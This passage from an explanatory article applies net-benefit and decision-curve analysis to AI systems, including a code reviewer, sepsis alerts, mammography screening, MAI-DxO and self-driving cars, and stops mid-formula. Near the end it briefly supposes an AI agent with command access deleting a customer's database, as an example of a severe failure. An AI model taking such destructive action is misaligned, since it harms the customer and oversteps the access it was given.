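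This pattern is common in medicine. Across 6,909 studies of medical tests, higher prevalence tended to accompany higher sensitivity and lower specificity. The odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest quarter of prevalence as in the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing someone without the condition were 0.47 times as high. One reason is that places with more disease often have sicker patients, whose disease is easier to detect.

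If the AI reviewer followed the same pattern, its sensitivity would fall to 73% on the mature codebase and its specificity would rise to 95%. Its net benefit would be 0.002 instead of −0.003, which would reverse the verdict again. There is no particular reason to expect code review to behave like medical tests, but the company should test the reviewer on the mature codebase before rejecting it over such a small margin.

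Performance can also vary with patients' characteristics. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* gives the example of an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in those with higher pressure. A positive result would raise a 20% risk of disease to 81% in the first group and 49% in the second.

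### Averaging over plausible prevalences

An ordinary decision curve covers many thresholds but only one prevalence, that of the test data. Liu, Wei and Lehmann, in *Applicability Area*, object that prevalence varies within a hospital and even more between hospitals. They calculate the range of prevalences in which a system with a given cutoff is better than both defaults. Without a running cost, the limits are:

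Lower limit = (1 − specificity) × H / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

Upper limit = specificity × H / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

With a harm of $100 and a benefit of $900, the AI reviewer is useful at prevalences from 1.4% to 33%, so the mature codebase falls just outside the range. (The published formulas also include a cost for the test, but with the wrong sign, so a more expensive test would appear useful in more places.)

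Liu and colleagues add up the ranges for all cutoffs to get a single score, the applicability area. On a diabetes dataset, the model with the largest area ranked 23rd by AUC. But the score gives a prevalence of 90% as much weight as one of 1%, so, like the ordinary Brier score, it can be higher for a model that is useful in situations that don't occur in practice.

Their objection is fair if someone applies a published curve to a new site unchanged. But if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the curve is easy to redraw by putting the new prevalence into the net benefit formula. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* recommends adjusting net benefit for the average risk in the population that will use the model.

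When the prevalence is uncertain, Flores and colleagues propose averaging net benefit over a plausible range of prevalences while keeping the threshold fixed. They spread the weight evenly over the log odds of prevalence, because a condition can be many times more common in one population than another. If the range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, for example, about half the weight is on prevalences below 1 in 1,000. At each prevalence, they use Bayes' rule to adjust the system's predicted probabilities to that prevalence before applying the threshold.

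There is a formula for the result, so the user does not have to repeat the calculation for every prevalence. Each test case has a break-even prevalence, q, at which its corrected probability equals t. At a threshold of 10%, a change with a stated probability of 55% on the original codebase is worth examining wherever the prevalence is at least 1%. One with a stated probability of 10% is worth examining only if the prevalence is at least 10%. If q is below a or above b, one replaces it with the nearer limit. In terms of the usual net benefit, each case then contributes:

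- With the event: log[(1 − q)/(1 − b)] / π
- Without the event: −t/(1 − t) × log(b/q) / (1 − π)

Here π is the prevalence in the test data. Dividing the total by the number of cases, and then by the difference between the log odds of b and a, gives the average net benefit. (Flores and colleagues reward true negatives instead of penalising false positives, which adds the same amount to every system's score.)

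Suppose the company expects prevalences between 1% and 10% across its codebases, and the reviewer has only the two cutoffs described above.

| Cutoff | Average net benefit |
|---|---|
| Original cutoff everywhere | 0.021 |
| Stricter cutoff everywhere | 0.019 |
| Stricter cutoff below a prevalence of 3.2%, original cutoff above it | 0.023 |

An average is useful for choosing one product for many sites, but it can hide harm at some of them. The original cutoff has a good average here but is harmful at prevalences below 1.4%. A company with only one codebase should use its own prevalence, or check whether the verdict changes within the range it considers plausible. Prevalence can also change after deployment, for instance if attackers change their behaviour, so the company may need to check again later.

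Averaging in this way still assumes label shift. With results from several sites, an alternative is the method of Wynants, Riley and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*. It analyses sensitivity, specificity and prevalence together, so it can account for correlations between them, and it produces a prediction interval for net benefit.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

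Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, with an alert at a score of 6 or more. Their published figures imply these counts:

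| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

With a prevalence of 6.6%, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, the predictive-value shortcut gave a useful threshold range of 5.4% to 12.1%. The alerts were therefore useful only to a hospital willing to do more than 7 but fewer than about 17 needless evaluations to find one case of sepsis. At the most favourable threshold, the net benefit was only 0.011, equivalent to finding about one case per 100 stays with no false alarms.

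Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. The definition determines both the prevalence and which alerts count as correct. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that the results of a different, locally trained model varied substantially with the definition.

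A later study compared how the first version of the Epic sepsis model performed at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

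Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The study set the cutoff at each system to detect 60% of sepsis cases. The useful ranges below follow from its figures.

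| Health system | Cutoff | Prevalence | Specificity | AUC | Useful range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 83% | 0.82 | 2.0% to 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 88% | 0.85 | 3.0% to 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 94% | 0.90 | 1.5% to 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 96% | 0.92 | 0.8% to 20% |

The second version was better than the first at every site. When both versions were set to detect 60% of cases, the first had positive predictive values of 7% to 14% and the second had values of 13% to 26%. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

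The results at one site were a poor guide to those at another. If MetroHealth had assumed Michigan's sensitivity and specificity and adjusted only for its own lower prevalence, it would have expected a positive predictive value of 6%, but the actual figure was 20%. The cutoffs also varied widely, so a hospital that copied another's could end up with far more alerts or far fewer detections than it expected.

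The 60% sensitivity excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model could not make a reliable prediction for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version without local tuning. Their overall sensitivity and specificity give a useful threshold range of 1.5% to 14.5% when each hospital stay counts as one case. But staff may receive several alerts about the same patient. When the researchers assessed each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one.

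The right figure for a hospital to use depends on what staff have to do after an alert. If a patient's first alert puts them on a watch list for the rest of their stay, the sensible unit is the stay, but if a nurse has to examine the patient after every alert, it is the individual prediction. In the second case, a hospital willing to accept ten needless examinations per case of sepsis should not use the system, even though the figures for whole stays support using it.

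### Updating models for local use

Many models become useful at a new site after a fairly simple correction. Researchers started with 269 published models for patients with acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks and unstable angina. No suitable trial had recorded the information needed to test 246 of them, so the researchers ran 28 tests of the other 23, using data from five large clinical trials.

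The median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.70, mostly because the trial patients were more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank. Calibration was a more serious problem, with a median error equal to 40% of the event rate. The researchers compared the models' net benefit with that of the default strategies at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Better than the defaults | About the same | Harmful |
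|---|---|---|---|
| Half the event rate | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Equal to the event rate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Twice the event rate | 54% | 21% | 25% |

The perfect result in the middle row is less informative than the other rows, because any model with a useful range is useful at a threshold equal to the event rate. Harm was also more common when the trial patients differed substantially from those used to develop the model. At a threshold of twice the event rate, 40% of the models were harmful in such cases, compared with 8% when the patients were similar.

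The researchers tried three ways of updating the models:

| Update | Median calibration error, as a share of the event rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Correct the intercept | 16% |
| Correct the intercept and slope | 10% |
| Re-estimate the model's coefficients | 6% |

With re-estimated coefficients, no model was harmful at thresholds equal to the event rate or twice as high. At a threshold of half the event rate, some models were still harmful when the patients differed substantially. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers fitted the updates to the same trial data they used to test the models. The trials were also old (the earliest started in 1975), so the exact figures may not apply to patients today.

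Correcting the intercept alone removed more than half of the typical calibration error. This correction requires only the local event rate and the model's own predictions, so a hospital with too few recorded outcomes to refit a model can start with it.

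## Comparison with existing practice, and the effects of deployment itself

A system can have a higher net benefit than both default strategies and still be worse than the people who already do the work. Surgeons do not give every woman with an ovarian tumour the advanced operation, nor do they give it to none of them. They choose, and a model is worth adopting only if it improves on their choices. The quantity to calculate is therefore a difference:

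Change in net benefit = (TP with the system − TP now)/N − (FP with the system − FP now)/N × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a second programmer at the company with the AI reviewer already reads every change and passes the risky-looking ones to the engineer. On the same 1,000 test changes, the second programmer catches 70 flawed changes and raises 60 false alarms. The AI reviewer also flags 60 of those 70 flawed changes and 15 of the 60 sound changes that she flagged.

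| Changes the engineer examines | Flaws caught | Needless reviews | Net benefit at 10% | Change from current practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the programmer flags (current practice) | 70 | 60 | 0.063 | – |
| Those the AI reviewer flags | 80 | 90 | 0.070 | +0.007 |
| Those either one flags | 90 | 135 | 0.075 | +0.012 |
| Those both flag | 60 | 15 | 0.058 | −0.005 |

The AI reviewer has a net benefit of 70 flaws per 1,000 changes compared with reviewing nothing, but only about seven compared with the programmer. A vendor that reports only the first figure makes its product look about ten times as valuable as it is to this company.

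The best arrangement depends on the threshold. Between 1.3% and 18%, the engineer should examine every change that either the programmer or the AI reviewer flags. Between 18% and 21%, the AI reviewer alone is best, and between 21% and 80%, the engineer should examine only the changes that both flag. These figures leave out the cost of the programmer's time. If her reading costs $5 per change, equivalent to 0.0056 true positives, the net benefit of the "either" arrangement at a 10% threshold falls to 0.069. The company would then do slightly better to rely on the AI reviewer alone, provided it costs almost nothing to run.

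The programmer and the AI system must judge the same cases, because the company cannot learn from separate tests how much their flags overlap. Suppose it knew only that the programmer catches 70 flaws with 60 false alarms and the system catches 80 with 90. The net benefit of examining everything that either one flags could then be anywhere from 0.063, the same as the programmer's alone, to 0.090.

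### How people respond to flags

The table is based on the assumptions that the programmer works the same way after the AI reviewer is deployed and that the engineer opens every flagged change, but either could be wrong.

People often ignore alerts where false alarms are common. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so ignoring them did not always do harm. The effect on net benefit depends on which flags people ignore. If the engineer skips half the AI reviewer's flags at random, its net benefit falls from 0.070 to 0.035, but it rises if she skips only flags that are obviously wrong.

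Over-reliance is harder to notice, because the flags look fine. In the example, the programmer catches 10 of the 20 flaws that the AI reviewer misses. If she starts skimming the changes it has not flagged and catches only 2 of those 20 flaws, the "either" arrangement finds 82 flaws instead of 90. If her false alarms stay the same, the arrangement's net benefit is 0.067, which is lower than that of the AI reviewer alone.

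Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured this kind of effect by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

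Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people alone were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. A person who can't tell which suggestions are wrong will overrule some good ones and accept some bad ones. The company should therefore test the arrangement it intends to use, with its own staff, because it can't predict the joint performance of staff and system from separate scores for each.

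### Automated driving

The default strategies are of little use as comparisons for automated driving, because almost nobody proposes to end driving. The relevant comparison is with the harm done by the driver an automated vehicle would replace, and regulators have had to decide what kind of driver to assume.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving concluded in 2017 that approval is justified only if automated systems are expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. Engineers now usually call this condition a "positive risk balance". It is much the same test as requiring a positive change in net benefit, if one weights each crash by its severity.

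The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to be safer than they would be without such vehicles. The first aim is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

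Suppose that over some distance average drivers cause 100 injuries, careful drivers cause 60, and an automated vehicle causes 80. The vehicle has a positive risk balance but fails the careful-driver standard. If it would replace average drivers, keeping it off the road would result in 20 more injuries. But if it would replace careful professional taxi drivers, allowing it would add 20. Whether deployment reduces injuries therefore depends on which drivers the vehicle replaces, and neither standard determines that by itself.

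Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) how a strict safety standard for automated vehicles would affect road deaths. They compared allowing the vehicles in the United States once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They tested many combinations of assumptions about how quickly the vehicles would spread and improve. Waiting did not save a significant number of lives in the long run under any combination, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

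The result depends on the early vehicles continuing to improve. If approval removed the pressure to make them safer, a permanent 10% safety advantage could easily be worse than waiting for a 90% one. An early series of deaths might also turn the public against the technology. Still, the calculation shows that waiting also harms people, and a regulator who looks only at the crashes automated vehicles cause will not count that harm.

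Crash data have since made the choice easier for at least one company. By January 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles with no human driver. A study by Waymo's own researchers found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, up to September 2025. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles, so these distances provide better evidence about injuries than about deaths.

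With margins this large, the choice of human comparator matters less. A careful driver would need to have about a tenth of the average driver's serious crashes to match the later figure. Waymo has also compared its software with a stricter benchmark, a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In simulated versions of real fatal crashes, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Simulation is weaker evidence than crash data from real roads, but nobody has such data for drivers who never lose concentration.

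Rates per mile also leave out any change in how much people travel. If people switched from trains, which are much safer than cars, to cheap driverless taxis, some of the safety gain would disappear.

### When acting does not have the assumed effect

Even if staff act on every flag, a net benefit calculated from past data is correct only if acting has the effect assumed in the harm–benefit ratio. For the AI reviewer, the $900 benefit depends on the engineer finding and repairing each flaw in a flagged change. If she repairs only a share e of these flaws, the net benefit at a 10% threshold is 0.08e − 0.01, so the AI reviewer is still worth using as long as she repairs more than one in eight.

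The error can be much worse when a model predicts an outcome that treatment may or may not change. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to those with the longest expected survival. Researchers use the hospital's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the people it would have helped and treats those who gain nothing.

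Some invented numbers show why nobody would notice. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital previously treated all of them.

| Alive at six months | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| With radiotherapy | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Without radiotherapy | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The model predicts 70% survival for the first group and 40% for the second, and it is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records. If the hospital treats only people with a predicted survival above 50%, 20 more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. Treating only the patients with fast-growing tumours would have spared just as many people the side effects without any additional deaths.

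Calculating net benefit would not have prevented the mistake. If a treated survivor counts as a true positive and the threshold is 50%, the model's net benefit on the old records is (70 − 30)/200 = 0.20, compared with 0.10 for treating everyone and 0 for treating no one. This counts the survival of 70 people as a benefit of radiotherapy, although they would have lived anyway. The hospital needed to know what difference treatment makes to each group, and it could not learn that from its records because they contained no untreated patients.

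Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under ordinary conditions, a model can harm patients while its AUC stays stable or rises after deployment. They consider two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. When the treatment helps both groups and the hospital gives it only to the group with the better prognosis, the AUC never falls after deployment, however many patients the new policy harms. In their simulations, harmful models with a stable or rising AUC appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

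A hospital that monitored only the AUC could also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that was saving lives. Suppose doctors who previously treated no one start giving a preventive drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, the high-risk group's heart attack rate drops closer to the low-risk group's, and the AUC falls.

### Why unchanged calibration can be a bad sign

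Calibration after deployment is more informative than AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on the old data and remains calibrated once doctors use it to choose treatment, its use has not changed the predicted outcome for any group.

Before deployment, each group's outcome rate equals the model's prediction. If this is still true afterwards, each group's rate is unchanged, so either its treatment is the same or the change in treatment made no difference. In the radiotherapy example, the prediction for patients with fast-growing tumours stays at 40% while their actual survival falls to 20%, so a calibration plot would show that something had changed. Judging whether the change was good or bad requires checking whether survival rose or fell.

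The paper's claim that a model is useless for treatment decisions if it stays calibrated after deployment is too strong. If a hospital uses a model to stop giving a treatment to patients it does not help, their survival stays the same and the model stays calibrated, but they avoid the side effects. The hospital in the example was hoping for this benefit.

The result also does not apply to systems that detect something already present. Examining a code change does not affect whether it has a flaw, so the AI reviewer can be calibrated before and after deployment and still be very useful. The same is true of ADNEX, since the surgeon's choice of operation does not affect whether a tumour is malignant. The difficulty arises when a system forecasts events that the response may prevent, such as heart attacks or sepsis. If a warning leads a nurse to give antibiotics in time, the patient may never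 meet the definition of sepsis, and the successful warning will look like a false alarm in the records.

Comparing patients' outcomes before and after deployment doesn't isolate the model's effect, because other things change over the same period, including other treatments and the mix of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals. Randomising individual patients is sometimes unsuitable because a doctor who has learned from the model with one patient may also treat patients in the control group differently.

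### A randomised trial in breast screening

Individual randomisation works well for mammography, where staff can send each set of images down one of two routes. Sweden's MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system assigned the images to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore compared radiologists working with the AI system against the existing service.

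The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The first and last rows below follow from its figures.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Standard reading |
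|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False positives | about 15 | about 15 |

Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with no more false positives. The change in net benefit is therefore about 0.0014 at every threshold, and nobody has to agree on a harm–benefit ratio to prefer it. The AI system also saved labour. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work. (The headline is misleading, since the AI group had fewer interval cancers.)

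The value of the extra detections is less certain. If each one had prevented an interval cancer, the AI group would have had 1.4 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women than the control group, but it had only 0.21 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused trouble. Finding the first kind early may help a great deal, but treating the second kind only does harm, and net benefit counts both as full true positives. The types of interval cancer are somewhat encouraging, as the AI group had 75 invasive ones compared with 89 in the control group, and 38 larger or more advanced ones compared with 48.

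The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, which Gommers and colleagues defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of interval cancers between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its target but did not establish a reduction. This is enough to justify adoption in a screening programme that is short of radiologists, since it would get results at least about as good with much less reading time. The trial covered one country and a single round of screening, and AJMC (2026) notes that less experienced radiologists might get different results. That caution seems justified, since inexperienced readers followed wrong suggestions much more often than experienced ones in the study by Dratsch and colleagues.

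### Microsoft's simulated cases

In October 2026 *Science* published a study of the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a Microsoft system that uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors discussing what to ask and which tests to order. The differences in this study were much larger than MASAI's. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives the results for two sets of cases, one from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and one from the records of emergency admissions.

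| Correct diagnoses | Number of cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases | 304 | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| Emergency department cases | 325 | 80.3% | 46.8% |

Each case began with a short description. The physician or MAI-DxO then asked questions and ordered tests, and a second AI system answered from the case record. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) explains that this second system made up a plausible result when the record did not include a test. A third AI system compared the final diagnosis with the correct one.

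The choice of comparator affected the size of the gap. For the preprint, Microsoft recruited 21 generalists and told them not to use search engines or other online sources, partly because the published answers were online. They diagnosed 19.9% of the hard cases correctly. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the restrictions removed resources modern medicine depends on, including textbooks and colleagues. The *Science* study partly addresses this objection, since its physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Reference materials therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap.

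Help from colleagues might close more of the gap. In practice, a generalist would usually refer these patients to a specialist, and the study did not include teams of specialists. The individual generalist is the right comparison for a remote clinic with one doctor and no specialist nearby, but a teaching hospital needs to compare the AI system with its whole referral system.

The preprint also recorded the cost of the tests, which is part of the harm of any diagnostic policy. The physicians in the study spent an average of $2,963 per case. One version of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy for $2,396 per case, so the system's advantage did not come simply from ordering more tests. The most accurate version reached 85.5% for $7,184 per case, almost $4,800 more for an extra 5.6 percentage points.

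Net benefit can't be calculated from the hard cases, however, because every patient in them had a serious and unusual illness. As the preprint acknowledges, this made it impossible to measure false positives. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a rare disease, and that MAI-DxO would find eight of them where a doctor finds four. If MAI-DxO also wrongly suspected one in 1% of the other patients, and the doctor did so in none, using it would lead to about 2.5 needless investigations for each extra case found. At 5%, it would lead to more than 12. Doing 2.5 needless investigations per extra case is probably worthwhile and doing 12 may not be, but 83% accuracy on the hard cases is compatible with either. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they came from admissions, so they probably leave out most of the people doctors examined and sent home.

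The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO is better than an individual generalist at diagnosing seriously ill patients from written information. This ability is important and is a good reason to test the system in hospitals. However, the study does not show how doctors would respond to the system's suggestions or whether their patients would recover more often. MASAI's smaller differences are better grounds for deployment because they came from real patients in a working service.

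Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study that came closer to practice. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency patients' cases. These patients had already been treated, so the model's answers could not affect them.

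Microsoft plans a study at the same Boston hospital. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and physicians will assess them independently. This should provide the missing false-positive rate for both the system and the physicians, measured on the same patients. But if the physicians' own assessments continue to determine treatment, it will still take a randomised trial to find out whether patients do better when their doctors use the system.

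## How much evidence a verdict needs

The AI reviewer's net benefit of 0.07 comes from one batch of 1,000 changes, and another batch would have given a slightly different figure. To see how different, give each change a score. At a threshold of 10%, compared with reviewing nothing, a true positive scores 1, a false positive scores −1/9 and everything else scores 0. Net benefit is the average score, so the usual formula for the standard error of an average applies:

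Average squared score = 0.08 × 1 + 0.09 × 1/81 = 0.0811

Variance = 0.0811 − 0.07² = 0.0762

Standard error = √(0.0762/1,000) = 0.0087

The 95% confidence interval is 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.0087, or 0.053 to 0.087.

The same method works for comparing the system with reviewing every change. Flagged changes now score 0, because the engineer opens them either way. A true negative scores t/(1 − t) for the review it saves, and a missed flaw scores −1.

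| Threshold | Reviewer's lead over reviewing everything | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.070 | 0.060 to 0.080 |
| 3% | 0.005 | −0.004 to 0.014 |
| 2% | −0.003 | −0.012 to 0.005 |

At a 3% threshold, about 96% of the variance comes from the 20 missed flaws. If the reviewer had missed 26, reviewing everything would have been better. The number of missed flaws matters much more here than the total of 1,000 changes.

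A second source of uncertainty is a shortage of cases near or above the cutoff. When a company compares two cutoffs, only the cases between them count, and there may be few. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (Cruz and Korthauer, 2023) shows that such a shortage can produce misleading intervals from the bootstrap, which redraws the test cases at random many times and recalculates net benefit each time. In a simulation where 1% of people had the event, few samples contained anyone with a predicted risk above 75%, so the bootstrap interval at that threshold usually had zero width and almost never contained the true value.

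None of these intervals accounts for differences between sites. Testing more patients at Michigan, for example, would not have shown how well the Epic sepsis model worked at MetroHealth.

### Whether to wait for significance

Suppose the company's threshold is 3% and its engineer currently reviews everything. The AI reviewer has the higher net benefit, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. By the usual standard of statistical significance, the company should not switch.

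Vickers and colleagues argued in 2023 that statistical significance has no place in the decision. A scientist can decline to reject a hypothesis and wait for more data, but the company has to handle tomorrow's changes somehow, and keeping the old arrangement is also a choice. Their example is a statistician who can take either of two buses to the station. One has arrived in time for the train on 70% of days and the other on 67%. The difference is far from significant, but the statistician should obviously take the first bus. The size of the difference doesn't matter either, provided that the calculation already includes every drawback.

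Requiring statistical significance can also make research impractical. Vickers and colleagues imagine a study of 600 men in which a biopsy model saves the equivalent of nine biopsies per 100 men at a 10% threshold. The confidence interval for its advantage over biopsying everyone just includes zero. Significance would require four or five times as many men at that threshold and about 12,000 at a 7.5% threshold. At 5%, even 250,000 would probably be too few. Meanwhile, doctors would keep performing biopsies that are unnecessary according to the best available estimate.

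They do want good statistical evidence that a model's predictors are related to the outcome, because a model built on noise can look useful in a small sample. They also think uncertainty should influence whether to do more research.

Cruz and Korthauer allow that a cautious decision-maker may want to be fairly sure a new practice is better before replacing an established one, because the switch can have costs that nobody can recover if the new practice turns out to be worse. They propose measuring confidence by the probability that the system is useful, meaning better than both defaults, which is more direct than a significance test.

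Their method describes what the test reveals about prevalence, sensitivity and specificity with three beta distributions, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. If the counts are the only information, these are:

- Prevalence: Beta(100, 900), from the changes with and without a flaw
- Sensitivity: Beta(80, 20), from the flaws caught and missed
- Specificity: Beta(810, 90), from the sound changes left alone and flagged

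A computer draws thousands of values from each distribution, calculates net benefit for every draw and counts how often the system is best. At a threshold of 3%, the AI reviewer has about an 86% probability of being useful. By default, Cruz and Korthauer's software initially assumes that every value of each proportion is equally likely, which lowers the probability to about 83%. This initial assumption matters because there are so few missed flaws.

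The probability must be about the difference in net benefit between strategies. In Cruz and Korthauer's analysis of 2,403 women, the net benefit intervals for ADNEX and for treating everyone overlapped at a threshold of 6%. But because both net benefits rise and fall together with the prevalence, the interval for the difference was narrow, from 0.009 to 0.018, and the probability that ADNEX was useful was over 99.9%. At a threshold of 41%, ADNEX's net benefit was 0.003 higher than that of a hypothetical existing test, with a 74% probability that ADNEX was better. Someone who cares only about the expected result would switch to ADNEX, while a cautious hospital might wait.

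Vickers and colleagues have the stronger argument about the choice itself. If switching is expensive, the company can subtract the expense from the system's net benefit. A fixed bar of 95% accounts for this expense poorly, because it is the same whether a mistake would waste an afternoon or a year. But the worry about acting too early has some merit, because deployment can cut off the evidence. Once the engineer stops opening unflagged changes, she no longer sees the missed flaws on which the verdict depends, so waiting is worth as much as what the company would learn from it.

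### What a further study is worth

At a 3% threshold, reviewing everything is better than using the AI reviewer in 14% of the draws, by an average of 0.0028. Choosing the reviewer now therefore loses an expected 0.14 × 0.0028, or about 0.0004 true positives per change, compared with knowing the truth. Statisticians call this the expected value of perfect information. If a needless review costs $100, a 3% threshold means catching a flaw is worth about $3,200, so perfect information would be worth a little over $1 per change.

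Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) made this calculation in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, for a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They tested the model on 500 patients, with a 2% threshold for more aggressive treatment.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Net benefit of the model | 0.0692 |
| Net benefit of treating everyone | 0.0672 |
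| 95% interval for the difference | −0.0050 to 0.0055 |
| Probability that the model is useful | 75.9% |
| Expected value of perfect information | 0.0005 |

The United States has more than 800,000 heart attacks a year. Over that many patients, a loss of 0.0005 per patient is equivalent to missing 400 people who need the treatment, or to treating 19,600 needlessly. The researchers concluded that another study was justified, since such studies often use existing records and are fairly cheap.

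No real study provides perfect information, so Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, calculate the expected benefit of a study of a given size. They simulate its possible results, work out which strategy would be best given each result, and average the gain in net benefit compared with choosing now. They base the choice of strategy on expected net benefit, and the separate decision about whether to do more research on how much net benefit they expect to lose to uncertainty.

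Suppose the company could test the AI reviewer on another 1,000 changes. With a 3% threshold, the result would reverse its choice only if the reviewer missed about 30 or more flaws, and the probability of that is about 8%. Averaged over all possible results, the test is worth about $0.40 for each later change. If the company has old changes whose flaws it already knows, the test costs almost nothing and the company should run it before deciding. If it has to keep reviewing everything during the test, it gives up the roughly $16 per change it expects to gain from using the AI reviewer, or $16,000 in all. It would need about 40,000 later changes to earn that back, so it should deploy now unless it is large enough to expect more than that.

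At a threshold of 10%, the company should deploy now, because no plausible result would change that decision. At 2%, it should not deploy yet. But the engineer will open every change anyway, so the company can run the reviewer in the background and record what it flags.

### Severe failures that nobody has seen

A severe failure is one whose harm is many times the benefit of an ordinary success, such as when an AI agent that can run commands deletes a customer's database. If no severe failure occurs during testing, a calculation from the test counts puts this harm at zero, even after only ten runs.

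If severe failures happen independently at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

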